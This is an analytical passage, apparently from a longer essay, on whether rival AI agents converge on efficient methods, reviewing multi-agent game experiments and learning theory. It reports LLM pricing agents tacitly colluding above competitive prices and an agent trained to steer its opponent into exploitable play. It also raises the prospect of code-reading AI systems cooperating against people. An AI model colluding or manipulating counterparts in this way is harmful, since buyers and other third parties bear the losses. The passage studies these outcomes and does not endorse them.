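One of the two games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and collect coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2. Taking an opponent's coin therefore lowers the combined score by 1.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores from ten runs of each pairing to calculate how the three types would spread under the replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, the payoff maximisers completely displaced both other types from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative maximisers and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, and the starting mixture determined which prevailed.

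The Coin Game gives Hendrycks's argument some support, because the agents that refused to exploit others disappeared. But deceptive agents disappeared too, and they never did much better than their opponents in either game. The prisoner's dilemma shows that agents with a constraint can survive, but it gives less support to the reply from commitment, because ordinary retaliation seems to have protected the cooperators more than any commitment written into the code. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and ended up as variants of Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Retaliation is harder to program on a grid of moving coins, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that this may be why the two games had different results.

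The reply also has a limit that would remain even if agents became more capable. Commitments protect those who can make and check them. Two AI systems that can read each other's code may avoid harming one another and still act together against people who can't read it.

### When users copy the winner

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* tested imitation on a larger scale. Its 512 simulated users each chose one of three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and gave their agent either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude. The agents played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64, and users copied the model and attitude of peers who scored higher.

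The simplest of the three games shows why group size matters. Each player has one unit per round, which it can keep or put into a pot. The pot doubles and is split equally among all players. Each player ends the round with 2 units if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. In a group of 4, a player that contributes gets back half a unit from its own contribution, so it loses 0.5 by cooperating. In a group of 64, it gets back about 0.03, so it loses nearly the whole unit.

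In the second game, a group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute. In the third, players draw on a stock that regrows unless they take too much. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* ran each game 100 times at each group size, for 2,000 generations of copying, with occasional random changes of model or attitude. Welfare is the players' total payoff, scaled from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

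| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pot | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Regrowing stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the large groups, users converged on the Selfish attitude and earned little. A welfare of 4% in the first game means that players earned about 1.04 a round when they could have earned 2. More Collective users survived in small groups, probably because some groups consisted entirely of them and did so well that others copied their members.

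Users had only a moderate preference for copying peers with higher payoffs. They copied a peer with the same payoff half the time, and the largest possible difference raised the probability only to 73%. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* varied the strength of this preference and found that large groups still carried the greater risk. The model leaves out switching costs and brand loyalty, and its players are anonymous and see only how many others cooperated in the last round. Users who could tell which agents had defected, and refuse to deal with them, might do much better.

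### Selection and training among language models

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, studied selection directly in a series of evolutionary tournaments. Most began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, an OpenAI model and a Google model. On each move, both players scored 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. In each of a tournament's five phases, everyone played everyone else, and then the strategies that had scored above average gained copies at the expense of those below.

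The main variable was the chance that a match would end after each move. With these payoffs, a player that defects gains 2 at once but can lose 2 on every later move, so the threat of lasting retaliation deters defection only if the match will last at least one more move on average. The average number of remaining moves is nine with a 10% chance of ending, three with 25%, and only a third with 75%.

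The results followed this pattern. In the tournaments at 10% and 25% that used the newer models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both models cooperated in more than three-quarters of their moves and neither lost copies. At 25%, no strategy gained or lost any copies. At 75%, Gemini cooperated in only 2% of its moves, while the OpenAI model cooperated in 96% and was extinct by the third phase. The final population was 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent.

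Gemini and the OpenAI model had nearly the same average score in that tournament, 2.207 and 2.171 points a move. Gemini spread because it beat the average in each phase, but it could do so only while there were cooperators to exploit, and none were left once it had won. Gemini defected on nearly every move and the other survivor always opens with defection, so survivors score about 1 point a move against each other, a third of the score for mutual cooperation. Gemini's early scores would have made its method look twice as productive as it was after it won.

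Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so the exact numbers mean little. But theory predicts both the collapse of cooperation at 75% and its survival in longer matches.

Agents that learn by reinforcement can reach the same bad outcome without selection. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each copy tried to raise its own score and treated the other as a fixed part of the environment. Both converged on defection and earned an average of 1 a round, even though episodes lasted 20 rounds and each agent could see the last pair of moves. The researchers also trained one agent over a series of its opponent's updates, so that it could learn how its play changed the opponent's later behaviour. That agent learned to steer the opponent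 into a position it could exploit. In a version of the game designed to reward cooperation, the same technique led both agents to better results.

Training against more varied opponents seems to help. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents against a diverse set of co-players. The agents learned to identify their opponents during a game and choose the best response, and they came to cooperate even though each pursued only its own reward. If a method succeeds by beating the rivals actually present, the choice of training rivals partly determines which method succeeds.

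### Collusion on price

Cooperation, which has looked like the good outcome so far, can hurt buyers when it means that sellers keep prices high. Price competition is a prisoner's dilemma because each seller would gain by undercutting the other, but both earn lower profits if both do it. Buyers then benefit from the lower prices.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market and told them to pursue long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than competitive prices, although they had not been told to collude. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of the instructions considerably affected how much more they charged. The agents' efforts to avoid a price war seemed to be part of the reason for the higher prices.

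Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, examined how instructions affect agents' behaviour. Their agents, based on Gemini Pro, could not communicate. They converged on the competitive equilibrium when told to maximise their profit in the current round only. When they were told to maximise their own total over several rounds, their behaviour changed very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. They reached the highest joint total when the instructions also made clear that both could gain.

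In one of the two games, for instance, agents bid for shares of a resource. They read in their prompt that if everyone lowered their bids together, they would get the same shares for less money. The prompt also contained advice to signal with a low bid, match an opponent that did the same, and punish one that did not. The experiment therefore shows that the agents could carry out a collusive plan, but it is much weaker evidence that agents told only to look after themselves would think of one.

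In the bidding game, lower bids would move money from the seller to the agents without changing the total value. Two agents each value the whole resource at 2. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the resource and keeps a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but keeps 0.9. The agents gain 0.8 between them, and the seller loses 0.8.

In the other game, collusion does destroy value. It is a Cournot game, in which each firm chooses a quantity. The version that Yao and colleagues used has the same payoffs as a market in which two sellers produce at no cost and the price is 15 minus their combined output. Both agents began at the equilibrium quantity of 5. One then cut its output to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75, the amount that maximises their joint profit. In that market:

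- the price rises from 5 to 7.5;
- each seller's profit rises from 25 to about 28.1;
- the buyers' surplus, which is what the goods are worth to them beyond the price, falls from 50 to about 28.1.

The sellers gain 6.25 between them and the buyers lose about 21.9. An observer who measured only the agents' payoffs would conclude that the agents had found a more efficient method.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the arrangement would hold by forcing one agent to raise its output to 5.625. The other retaliated by producing 5, then returned to 3.75 as soon as the first cut back. Near the end of the game, with little future profit left to protect, an agent began to produce more, and in the last round it maximised its own profit. In larger groups, agents cooperated if they could see each rival's output, but behaved erratically if they saw only the total. A regulator that wants competitive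 prices might therefore restrict what pricing agents can learn about one another, although the same information helps agents imitate better methods.

Collusion is not inevitable, however: most of the standard algorithms in *How language model agents reshape price competition* avoided it.

### Conventions

Sometimes a method wins only because others already use it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired language-model agents at random and asked each to choose a name from a shared list. Both agents received a reward if their choices matched and a penalty if they did not. Each agent had a record of only its own recent encounters and no information about the rest of the population, yet whole populations settled on a single name.

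No name earned a higher reward than another, so the one that prevailed was no more efficient than the rest. Populations came to favour certain names even when individual agents showed no preference at the start, because slight tendencies grew as the agents reacted to one another, so the winner was not always decided by luck. A large enough minority that insisted on a different name could also convert the other agents.

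Users of a name lose little by changing it once others have changed. If the established name had been like the old protocol, worth 8 with or without a partner, an agent would have gained by joining a committed group only once more than 80% of its encounters were with that group.

### Telling the efficient method from the merely winning one

To know which of two methods will spread and whether it is the efficient one, an experimenter needs four payoffs, one for an agent using each method against a rival using each method. Comparing the agent's payoffs from the two methods while the rival's method stays fixed shows which one the agent will prefer. The method that is better for the group is the one with the higher payoff when everyone uses it.

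For the bidders in the first table, A does better than B against either rival, but when everyone uses the same method, B earns 50 and A earns 40. A is the winning method and B the efficient one. If A always earned 8 a job and B always earned 10, and they won equally many jobs, B would come out ahead in both comparisons. With the protocols, the group does better with the new one, and an agent's best choice depends on which one its rival uses. With many agents, the experimenter has to test several mixtures of methods, since a method may do well when 10% of agents use it and badly when 90% do.

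Experiments often report who won, or what the winner earned while it was still competing with the losers. They also need to report what the winner earns once the losers are gone and it interacts only with copies of itself. If a method's users have customers or suppliers, experimenters must count those parties' gains and losses too, or they will mistake collusion for efficiency.

An experimenter could check the result by offering the agents a binding agreement to switch from A to B together. If they had converged on A because it won, and knew their own payoffs, they would all accept, but they would turn it down if A was already the best method for all of them.

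## The case that rivals keep different or inferior methods

Agents might also turn down a binding agreement to switch to B because none of them has tried it and they all expect it to earn less. They could remain wrong for as long as they compete. On the third view, such outcomes are common, and convergence on the best method is a special case. It requires that some agent pays to try the method instead of waiting for a rival to do so, that the method stays better as it spreads, and that the agents' learning stabilizes.

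### Methods that nobody tries

Suppose an agent earns 8 per job with method A and has never used B. It thinks B would earn 10 with a probability of 1/4 and 6 otherwise, which averages 7. One trial would show which is true, but it would lower the agent's expected earnings on that job by 1. If B turns out to earn 10, the agent keeps it and gains 2 on every later job. Before the trial, the expected gain is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 per later job, so the trial raises expected total earnings only if more than two jobs remain after it.

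An agent whose jobs continue indefinitely has to weigh the future against the present. With a discount factor of *δ*, the later gains are worth 0.5 × *δ* / (1 − *δ*), which exceeds 1 only if *δ* is above 2/3. An agent with a discount factor of 0.6 will therefore never try B. If B actually earns 10, the agent earns 2 less than it could on every job, and it never sees a result that contradicts its beliefs because it only uses A.

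The agent is less willing to experiment when A is more profitable. If A earned 9, the trial would cost 2 for a prospective gain of only 0.25 per later job. The trial would then be worthwhile only with more than eight later jobs, or a discount factor above 8/9.

Neshenko and Ryall (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, modelled a whole market of firms that let AI agents choose their strategies. Each agent has:

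- a catalogue of business models, which is finite but may contain trillions;
- a list of the results it can record, such as prices, market shares and its rivals' profits;
- a finite library of theories that predict results, with a probability attached to each theory.

Each period, the agent forecasts a fixed number of periods ahead and picks the business model with the highest expected profit. It then uses the result to update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, but never sees what another choice would have earned.

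Neshenko and Ryall proved that such a market almost surely reaches an approximate self-confirming equilibrium in finite time. From then on, each agent chooses what is best according to its own forecasts, which are nearly perfect for the results it encounters. But its forecasts for business models it doesn't use can stay wrong forever, so an accurate forecasting record is no evidence that an agent has found the best method. The proof assumes that one theory in each agent's library is correct and that the market's underlying rules never change, so agents can get locked into an inferior method even under favourable conditions.

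In the main example, two agents act as firms that produce at a cost of 10 per unit and sell at a price of 100 minus their combined output. Each can produce 22.5 units (half the monopoly output), 30 (the equilibrium quantity) or 45 (the quantity under perfect competition). If its rival produces 22.5 and random noise in the price is ignored, an agent earns about 1,013 by producing 22.5 and 1,125 by producing 30. But both agents start out believing that producing 30 would lower the price too much. They produce 22.5 because they expect to earn 837 from it and only 778 from producing 30. The high prices that follow make them more confident in that choice, and they learn nothing about producing 30.

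Unlike the collusion in the experiments, this arrangement does not depend on a threat of retaliation. Each agent has a false belief that costs it money, although the two false beliefs together benefit both firms. If both agents produced 30 units, each would earn only 900, and buyers would pay 40 per unit instead of 55.

The model also lets a human manager pay to search for a business model that is missing from the catalogue. Let *p* be the chance that the search succeeds, *s* the saving per period if it does, and *d* the number of periods for which it disrupts the market. Let *q* be the chance that the market then becomes as comfortable as before, *K* the cost of the search and of any retaliation, and *V* the value of carrying on unchanged. The manager should search only if

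*p* × *δ*^*d* × (2*q* − 1) × *s* / (1 − *δ*) > *K* + *p* × (1 − *δ*^*d*) × *V*.

The last term is larger for a more profitable firm. Suppose *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.8, *s* is 2, *d* is 2, *K* is 5 and the discount factor is 0.95. The left side is about 10.8. For a firm that earns 8 per period, *V* is 8 / 0.05 = 160 and the right side is 12.8, so the manager should not search. For a firm that earns 4, the right side is 8.9, so the search is worthwhile.

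This result depends on the assumption that a successful search costs the firm all its usual profit during the disruption. If the firm that earns 8 lost only half that profit, its manager should search too. Neshenko and Ryall also assume that AI agents cannot notice what their catalogues lack. That assumption is open to dispute, but the lock-in doesn't depend on it, since an agent can neglect a better method already in its catalogue.

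Those who expect convergence can reply that a software agent may do thousands of jobs, far more than the two that justify a trial in the first example. It could also deliberately try B on a random 1% of jobs, which it would expect to lose it 0.01 per job and would typically reveal B's true earnings within a few hundred jobs. This reply works well when there are few methods, but with a million, the same agent would need at least 100 million jobs to try each one once, unless it could learn about some methods from its results with others.

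An agent can correct its belief at no cost if it can see a rival using B. Neshenko and Ryall's agents may be able to see their rivals' profits, but that helps only with methods that some rival uses. In the two-firm example, neither agent ever produces 30, so neither can learn about that choice by watching the other.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

The same numbers show how long free-riding can delay the first trial when agents can see one another's results. Take two agents that both earn 8 with A, hold the same beliefs about B as before and have a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose for now that they don't compete, so one agent's success with B doesn't reduce what the other earns.

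The information from a trial is worth 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 4.5 to each agent. An agent on its own would try B at once, for a net gain of 3.5. With another agent present, it would gain the full 4.5 by waiting if the other tried B first. If both wait, it can try B in the next period, but the delay reduces its gain to 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent is indifferent between trying B and waiting, which happens when each tries B with probability 0.35 / 1.35, or about 26%, in every period. There is then a 55% chance that neither tries it in the first period, and the first trial comes 1.2 periods late on average. Each agent expects to gain 3.5, the same as it would have gained alone, so the delay cancels the whole benefit of sharing information. More agents make the delay longer. With ten, the chance that anyone tries B in a given period falls from 45% to 28%.

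Bolton and Harris (1999) analysed a richer version in *Strategic Experimentation*. Their agents divide their time between a safe method and a risky one whose results are noisy, so a single trial can't show which is better. They found the same free-riding, but also found that an agent may experiment more because a good result would encourage others to experiment, which would give it more results to learn from. Even so, the agents experimented less than was best for the group.

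Free-riding of this kind only delays a good method by a period or two, which matters little over thousands of jobs. Among rivals, it can prevent the method from being adopted at all. Suppose the others copy B one period after its first user begins to profit from it, and their competition then removes the gain. The trial is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the agent that makes it, less than the 1 it costs, so no agent ever tries B. An agent that could hide its results would have more reason to experiment, but its rivals would then find it harder to learn from them.

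Copying can also keep outdated methods in use. The anthropologist Alan Rogers described this problem, now called Rogers's paradox, in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* in 1988. Suppose the best method scores 10 and any outdated method scores 6. Each round, there is a 10% chance that the environment changes and makes every current method outdated. Some agents test methods themselves each round, which lowers their score by 1, so they always score 9. The others copy a random agent from the previous round.

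When copiers are rare, they nearly always copy an agent that tested. The copied method is still current 90% of the time, so copiers earn 9.6 on average and their numbers grow. As they become common, they increasingly copy one another, and outdated methods circulate for longer. Once two-thirds of the agents are copiers, a copied method is current only 75% of the time. Copiers then earn 9, the same as testers, and stop spreading. Agents now earn the same on average as they did before there were any copiers, but a sixth of them are using an outdated method at any given time.

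Rogers's copiers never check what they copy. Suppose instead that an agent copies first and runs its own test only if the copied method is outdated. If it can detect that before using the method, without losing any payoff, it earns 10 when the method is current and 9 when it is not, so it does at least as well as a tester. The winning strategy in Rendell and colleagues' tournament similarly learned when its payoffs had dropped. The paradox is therefore much less of a problem for agents that monitor their own results than for agents that copy blindly.

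### Methods that lose their advantage as they spread

A method can become less profitable as more agents use it, as with the cheap night-time computing. Suppose that agents using A always earn 8, while agents using B earn 10 − 4*x*, where *x* is the share of agents using B. The population settles with half the agents using B, because both methods then earn 8.

B has then lost all of its initial advantage. The average payoff would be highest, at 8.25, if only a quarter of the agents used B, each earning 9. But any agent using A could then gain by switching to B.

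Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested seven agents that shared a resource that could hold one to six of them. The agents used small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. In each round, an agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If the resource had room for every agent that tried, those agents each scored 1 and the others each lost 1. If too many tried, those agents each lost 1 and the others each scored 1.

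Each model predicted the next round's demand from recent figures. An agent's disposition determined whether it tended to follow that prediction or do the opposite. Dispositions could change in the more advanced versions of the experiment, and in the most advanced version, agents could also sense one another and form groups. They typically split into three that followed their predictions, three that did the opposite and one on its own. In a representative run, this split formed within about 50 rounds and stayed fairly stable for the rest of the 500 rounds.

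That is weak evidence that rivals become different on their own, because Johnson spaced the agents' dispositions evenly at the start and supplied the rules for grouping similar agents. The experiment is more informative about the effects of agents acting alike. When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, a population of identical models that learned from results overloaded it most often, since all seven could try to use it at once.

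Agents that ignored predictions and flipped weighted coins did best under scarcity. If the resource has room for one and each of seven agents tries it with a probability of 1/7, they overload it in about 26% of rounds. The agents that formed groups overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. The coin-flippers had an advantage, because Johnson set their odds using the capacity and the number of agents, which the other agents didn't know. When the resource had room for more than about 60% of the agents, the varied agents that learned almost never overloaded it.

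Some agents in the grouped population won 84% of rounds when there was room for only one, but staying away from an overloaded resource counted as a win. Since the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, these agents must have won at least three-quarters of all rounds by staying away.

The coin-flippers also suggest a reply to the argument from crowding. They behave differently in any given round, but they all use the same method. Similarly, every agent choosing between A and B could use B on a random half of its jobs, or whenever B is uncrowded. Both would remain in use, but rivals would have converged on a rule for choosing between them.

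### Methods that beat each other in a circle

Rival agents sometimes have no best method to converge on. Suppose that, as in rock-paper-scissors, early bids beat careful ones, cut-price bids beat early ones, and careful bids beat cut-price ones. A win scores 1 and a loss scores -1.

If 60% of agents bid early and 20% use each of the other methods, cut-price bidders earn 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 on average, early bidders earn 0 and careful bidders lose 0.4, so cut-price bidding spreads. Once it is common, careful bidding does best, and once careful bidding is common, early bidding does. Under the replicator dynamics, the product of the three shares stays constant, here at 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. The product would be 0 if a method disappeared and about 0.037 if the shares were equal, so neither happens and the cycle continues indefinitely. Kumar and colleagues measured cycles of this kind among the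 programs in *Digital Red Queen*.

Agents can keep cycling between methods even if their regret stays low, because over a full cycle no single method does much better than the rest. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that an agent's average behaviour can converge while its day-to-day behaviour cycles or becomes chaotic, even in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

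Better learning rules can stop the cycling. Milionis and colleagues list several algorithms that provably converge in zero-sum games, including optimistic mirror descent, which uses the last two rounds of play to anticipate the next. But in this example the agents would converge on using each method a third of the time. Longer horizons and visible rivals would not produce a single winning method either.

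### Methods that improve with use

Crowding makes a method worse as more agents use it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur studied the opposite case, in which each use improves a method for later users. Suppose agents choose one after another between methods A and B. A earns 8 at first and 0.1 more after each use. B earns 7 at first and 0.3 more after each use.

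The first agent chooses A because it earns 8 and B earns 7. The second chooses A because it now earns 8.1, and every later agent has even more reason to do the same. After 20 uses A earns 10, but B would have earned 13 after as many uses. The agents have converged on the worse method, even though each chose the one that earned more at the time.

In Arthur's main model, agents prefer different technologies and arrive in random order. A chance run of agents with the same preference can put one technology so far ahead that every later agent chooses it too. The outcome then depends on small accidents early on, so knowing how good the technologies are is not enough to predict which one wins.

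A longer horizon can prevent lock-in. Over *n* jobs, an agent that improves a method through its own use earns more in total with B than with A if 0.1 × (*n* − 1) is greater than 1, so *n* must be more than 11. A firm that expects to do hundreds of jobs should start with B and accept the early losses. Lock-in is more likely if the improvements benefit later agents instead, because no agent then has a reason to accept those losses. Economists disagree about how often lock-in happens in practice. Liebowitz and Margolis, for example, disputed the evidence that the QWERTY keyboard, the standard illustration, is inferior to its rivals.

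### What learning rules cannot guarantee

Could some learning rule at least bring agents to an equilibrium in every game? Reaching an equilibrium is a weaker result than converging on the best method, since an equilibrium can be inefficient. But if agents never settle at one, at least one of them always has a better reply to what its rivals are doing.

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied uncoupled rules, in which an agent's adjustments do not depend on the other agents' payoff functions. They proved that no such rule is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. An agent that knows only its own payoffs must react the same way to two games that differ only in its rivals' payoffs, and a reaction that leads to equilibrium in one may lead away from it in the other.

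Their theorem concerns deterministic rules that respond to the current state of play. It does not apply to agents that know their rivals' payoffs, and it allows an uncoupled rule to succeed in many games. It also leaves room for randomness and memory. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that agents that experiment at random and remember two periods can almost surely reach a pure equilibrium, one in which no agent randomises, if the game has one. One such rule works as follows:

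1. Check whether all agents made the same choices in each of the last two periods.
2. If they did, and your own choice was the best reply to the others', repeat it.
3. Otherwise, choose at random.

Once the agents have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there. Finding one can take an extremely long time, because there are ten billion combinations to search when ten agents each have ten methods. But typical games may be much easier than the worst ones. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, when there are many players and relatively few methods, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one.

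In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) dropped the restriction to uncoupled rules. They allowed any deterministic rule that moves play continuously from its current state and leaves it in place at an equilibrium. Their strict definition of convergence requires some quantity that keeps falling until play reaches an equilibrium and that has the same value at all equilibria connected to one another. They described a two-player game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors, in which no such rule converges in this sense.

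The equilibria of this game form a closed loop. A rule that satisfied the definition would carry every possible state of play into a thin tube around the loop. No continuous motion of this kind can do that, because the set of all possible states has no hole and the tube has one in the middle. Even reaching the loop would not guarantee a good result, since both players earn 1 at one of its equilibria and 0 at another.

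The loop depends on exact ties between payoffs, which are rare. For games without such ties, Milionis and colleagues gave a simple rule that converges, in which agents calculate one equilibrium and move straight toward it. Their impossibility result extends to a wider set of games if agents need only come close to an equilibrium, but that version also requires play to stop at every approximate equilibrium. The result does not cover rules that use randomness, and it covers rules with memory only under further assumptions.

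*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) argues that computation is the more general obstacle. Under a looser definition of convergence, heading straight for an equilibrium works in every game, including the one with the loop. But an agent must first find the equilibrium, and no known method does this quickly in all games. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that for every rule that always converges, even a single step is too hard to compute. They proved this for two families of rules, under standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly, but the general conjecture remains open.

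These results count against the claim that sufficiently capable agents will settle down in any competition, however complicated. They don't apply to two bidders who always earn 8 with A and 10 with B, because that game has one equilibrium and ordinary learning finds it.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) proved in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* that strictly dominated strategies survive in some games under every deterministic evolutionary rule that meets four mild requirements. The key requirement is that agents can adopt a good method that nobody is currently using. The replicator dynamics do not allow this, so the earlier result that they eliminate dominated strategies still holds.

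The bidders' cycle shows how a dominated strategy can survive. Suppose some agents use an imitation of cut-price bidding that always earns 0.1 less than the original, and agents switch to any method that does better than their own, at a rate proportional to the difference. When most agents bid early, careful bidders lose 0.4, cut-price bidders earn 0.4 and users of the imitation earn 0.3. Careful bidders therefore switch to the original at a rate of 0.8 and to the imitation at a rate of 0.7, however few agents already use the imitation. Its users also switch to the original, but slowly, at a rate of 0.1, so each turn of the cycle brings in new users before the old ones have all left.

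If agents instead copied other agents, and the original had 20 times as many users, copiers would meet it 20 times as often, and about 23 would adopt it for each one that adopted the imitation. The imitation would become relatively rarer and eventually disappear. But Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, found that some reasonable ways of copying still allow dominated strategies to survive, because they favour rare or common methods. For example, an agent might list the different methods it has seen and choose from the list without considering how many agents use each.

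A strictly dominated strategy can survive only if play never settles into an equilibrium, because no agent would use one there. Agents must also be willing to switch to any method that improves on their current one. If they switched only to the best method at the time, they would never choose the imitation, because the original always earns more. Hofbauer and Sandholm's calculations suggest that dominated strategies can keep a substantial share of users even when they are clearly worse.

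## Whether an agent can tell that a rival's method is better

In most of the examples so far, agents knew what each method earned or could find out in a single try. Real agents have to estimate this from results that also vary for other reasons. An agent may watch its rival closely and be willing to switch, but still keep the worse method because the rival's results don't look better than its own.

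Luck can hide a real advantage. The agent may also be unable to tell which part of the rival's method produces the advantage, a difficulty researchers call the credit-assignment problem. And the rivals may change their methods while the agent is still measuring their results.

### How many games it takes

Suppose two agents play a game without draws, and the one that uses method B wins 55% of the time. The agent that uses A wants to know whether B is better or its rival has been lucky. A conventional test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the methods are equally good (the 5% level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). If B's true win rate is *p*, the number of games needed is about

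[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| B's true win rate | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 195 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of games needed. The same holds for earnings. If the bidders earn 8 and 10 per job on average, and earnings on single jobs have a standard deviation of 10, telling the two methods apart to this standard takes about 390 jobs with each.

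An agent that loses nothing by switching doesn't need such a strict test and can adopt whichever method is ahead. If B wins 55% of the time, that choice is right about 84% of the time after 100 games, although the test would detect the difference only about 17% of the time. But an agent that loses something by switching has reason to want stronger evidence. An agent that watches many rivals also has more chances to be misled. If 20 rivals all use methods exactly as good as its own, there is about a 40% chance that the test will wrongly rate at least one of them as better.

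These figures assume that the games are independent. If the same opponent or market conditions affect many games in a row, the agent needs more games.

### Rivals that stand still

The tests in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* remove two of the three difficulties, because the opponent never changes and the market has no random element. The model received its own past decisions and profits, the total output and the price, but not the formulas that connect them. A run ended after 150 periods, or earlier if the model repeated the same decisions for more than ten.

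| Model | Runs that settled | Runs that settled on the optimum | Average periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 67 |

In two runs, a model settled on decisions that were not the best, even though chance played no part and the opponent never changed. Once a model stops varying its output, it learns nothing more about the alternatives, as in the lock-in described earlier. GPT-4's perfect record is only weak evidence that it reliably finds the optimum, since a model that found it just 37% of the time would have the same record in 5% of such experiments.

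GPT-4 also reached the optimum in all three runs against an opponent that recalculated its best response every period, though its output took longer to settle. When two GPT-4 agents faced each other, they kept output low, and prices averaged from 10% to more than 80% above the equilibrium level. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* attributes this to tacit collusion rather than a failure to optimise, partly because the agents invested close to the best amount. But full investment is best in this market whatever the rival does, so an agent can discover it without understanding its rival, while the best output depends on what the rival produces. GPT-4's success against steadier opponents makes collusion more plausible, but each agent may also have lost track of a rival that kept changing.

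A rival can also change its moves while following a fixed rule. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six language models play rock-paper-scissors against two simple bots:

- The win-stay bot repeats its move after a win. After a loss, it switches to the move that beats the one it just played.
- The lose-stay bot repeats its move after a loss. After a win, it switches to the move that loses to the one it just played.

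Both bots are easy to beat once an agent spots the rule. Against the win-stay bot, the agent should play the move that beats the last round's winning move. Against the lose-stay bot, it should play the last round's winning move again.

The models finished 4.5 wins ahead of the win-stay bot on average, compared with 2.0 for human players. But they finished 6.4 wins behind the lose-stay bot, while people finished 6.4 ahead of it. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, lost to the lose-stay bot by about 20 wins on average. People often repeat a move after winning and change it after losing, so the models may have beaten the win-stay bot by relying on this familiar pattern rather than working out the bot's rule. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

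### Learning from defeat in *CodeClash*

The tournaments in *CodeClash* are closer to real competition, because both rivals keep revising complicated methods. Eight language models competed in six games, which the benchmark calls arenas. Each of the 28 possible pairs of models played ten tournaments in each arena, which makes 1,680 tournaments. With 15 rounds in each, there were 25,200 rounds in total. A round works as follows:

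1. In the edit phase, each model has up to 30 turns at a command line to study and change its own program. It normally cannot see its opponent's.
2. In the competition phase, the two programs play each other, usually 1,000 times. The program with the higher score wins the round.
3. Each model receives the results and the logs of the games, and the next edit phase begins. A model remembers nothing from earlier rounds except what it wrote down in its own files.

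Noise is a minor problem here. Over 1,000 independent games, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, so a program that truly wins 55% of the time will almost always come out ahead. A model that loses a round can be fairly sure that its opponent's current program is better head-to-head, but it still has to work out why.

The models rarely recovered after losing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came first overall, won 71% of its rounds, but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. OpenAI's o3 won 65% of its rounds, but only 26% of those that followed a loss. After five losses in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model did so less than 10% of the time.

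*CodeClash* interprets these figures as an inability to reconsider a failing strategy. However, a model could produce similar figures without changing its program. Suppose it wins 95% of rounds in seven tournaments out of ten, and 15% in the other three, where the opponent is stronger. Its overall win rate is 71%. After a loss, it is probably in one of the harder tournaments, so its chance of winning the next round drops to about 25% after one loss and 15% after five. In the real tournaments, too, one model often won nearly every round. The comeback rates therefore show that losing models seldom caught up, but not whether they failed to learn or learned no faster than the winners.

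The models' behaviour during the edit phases is better evidence. GPT-5 served as a judge and examined the models' commands and the resulting output for signs that they had evidence for their changes:

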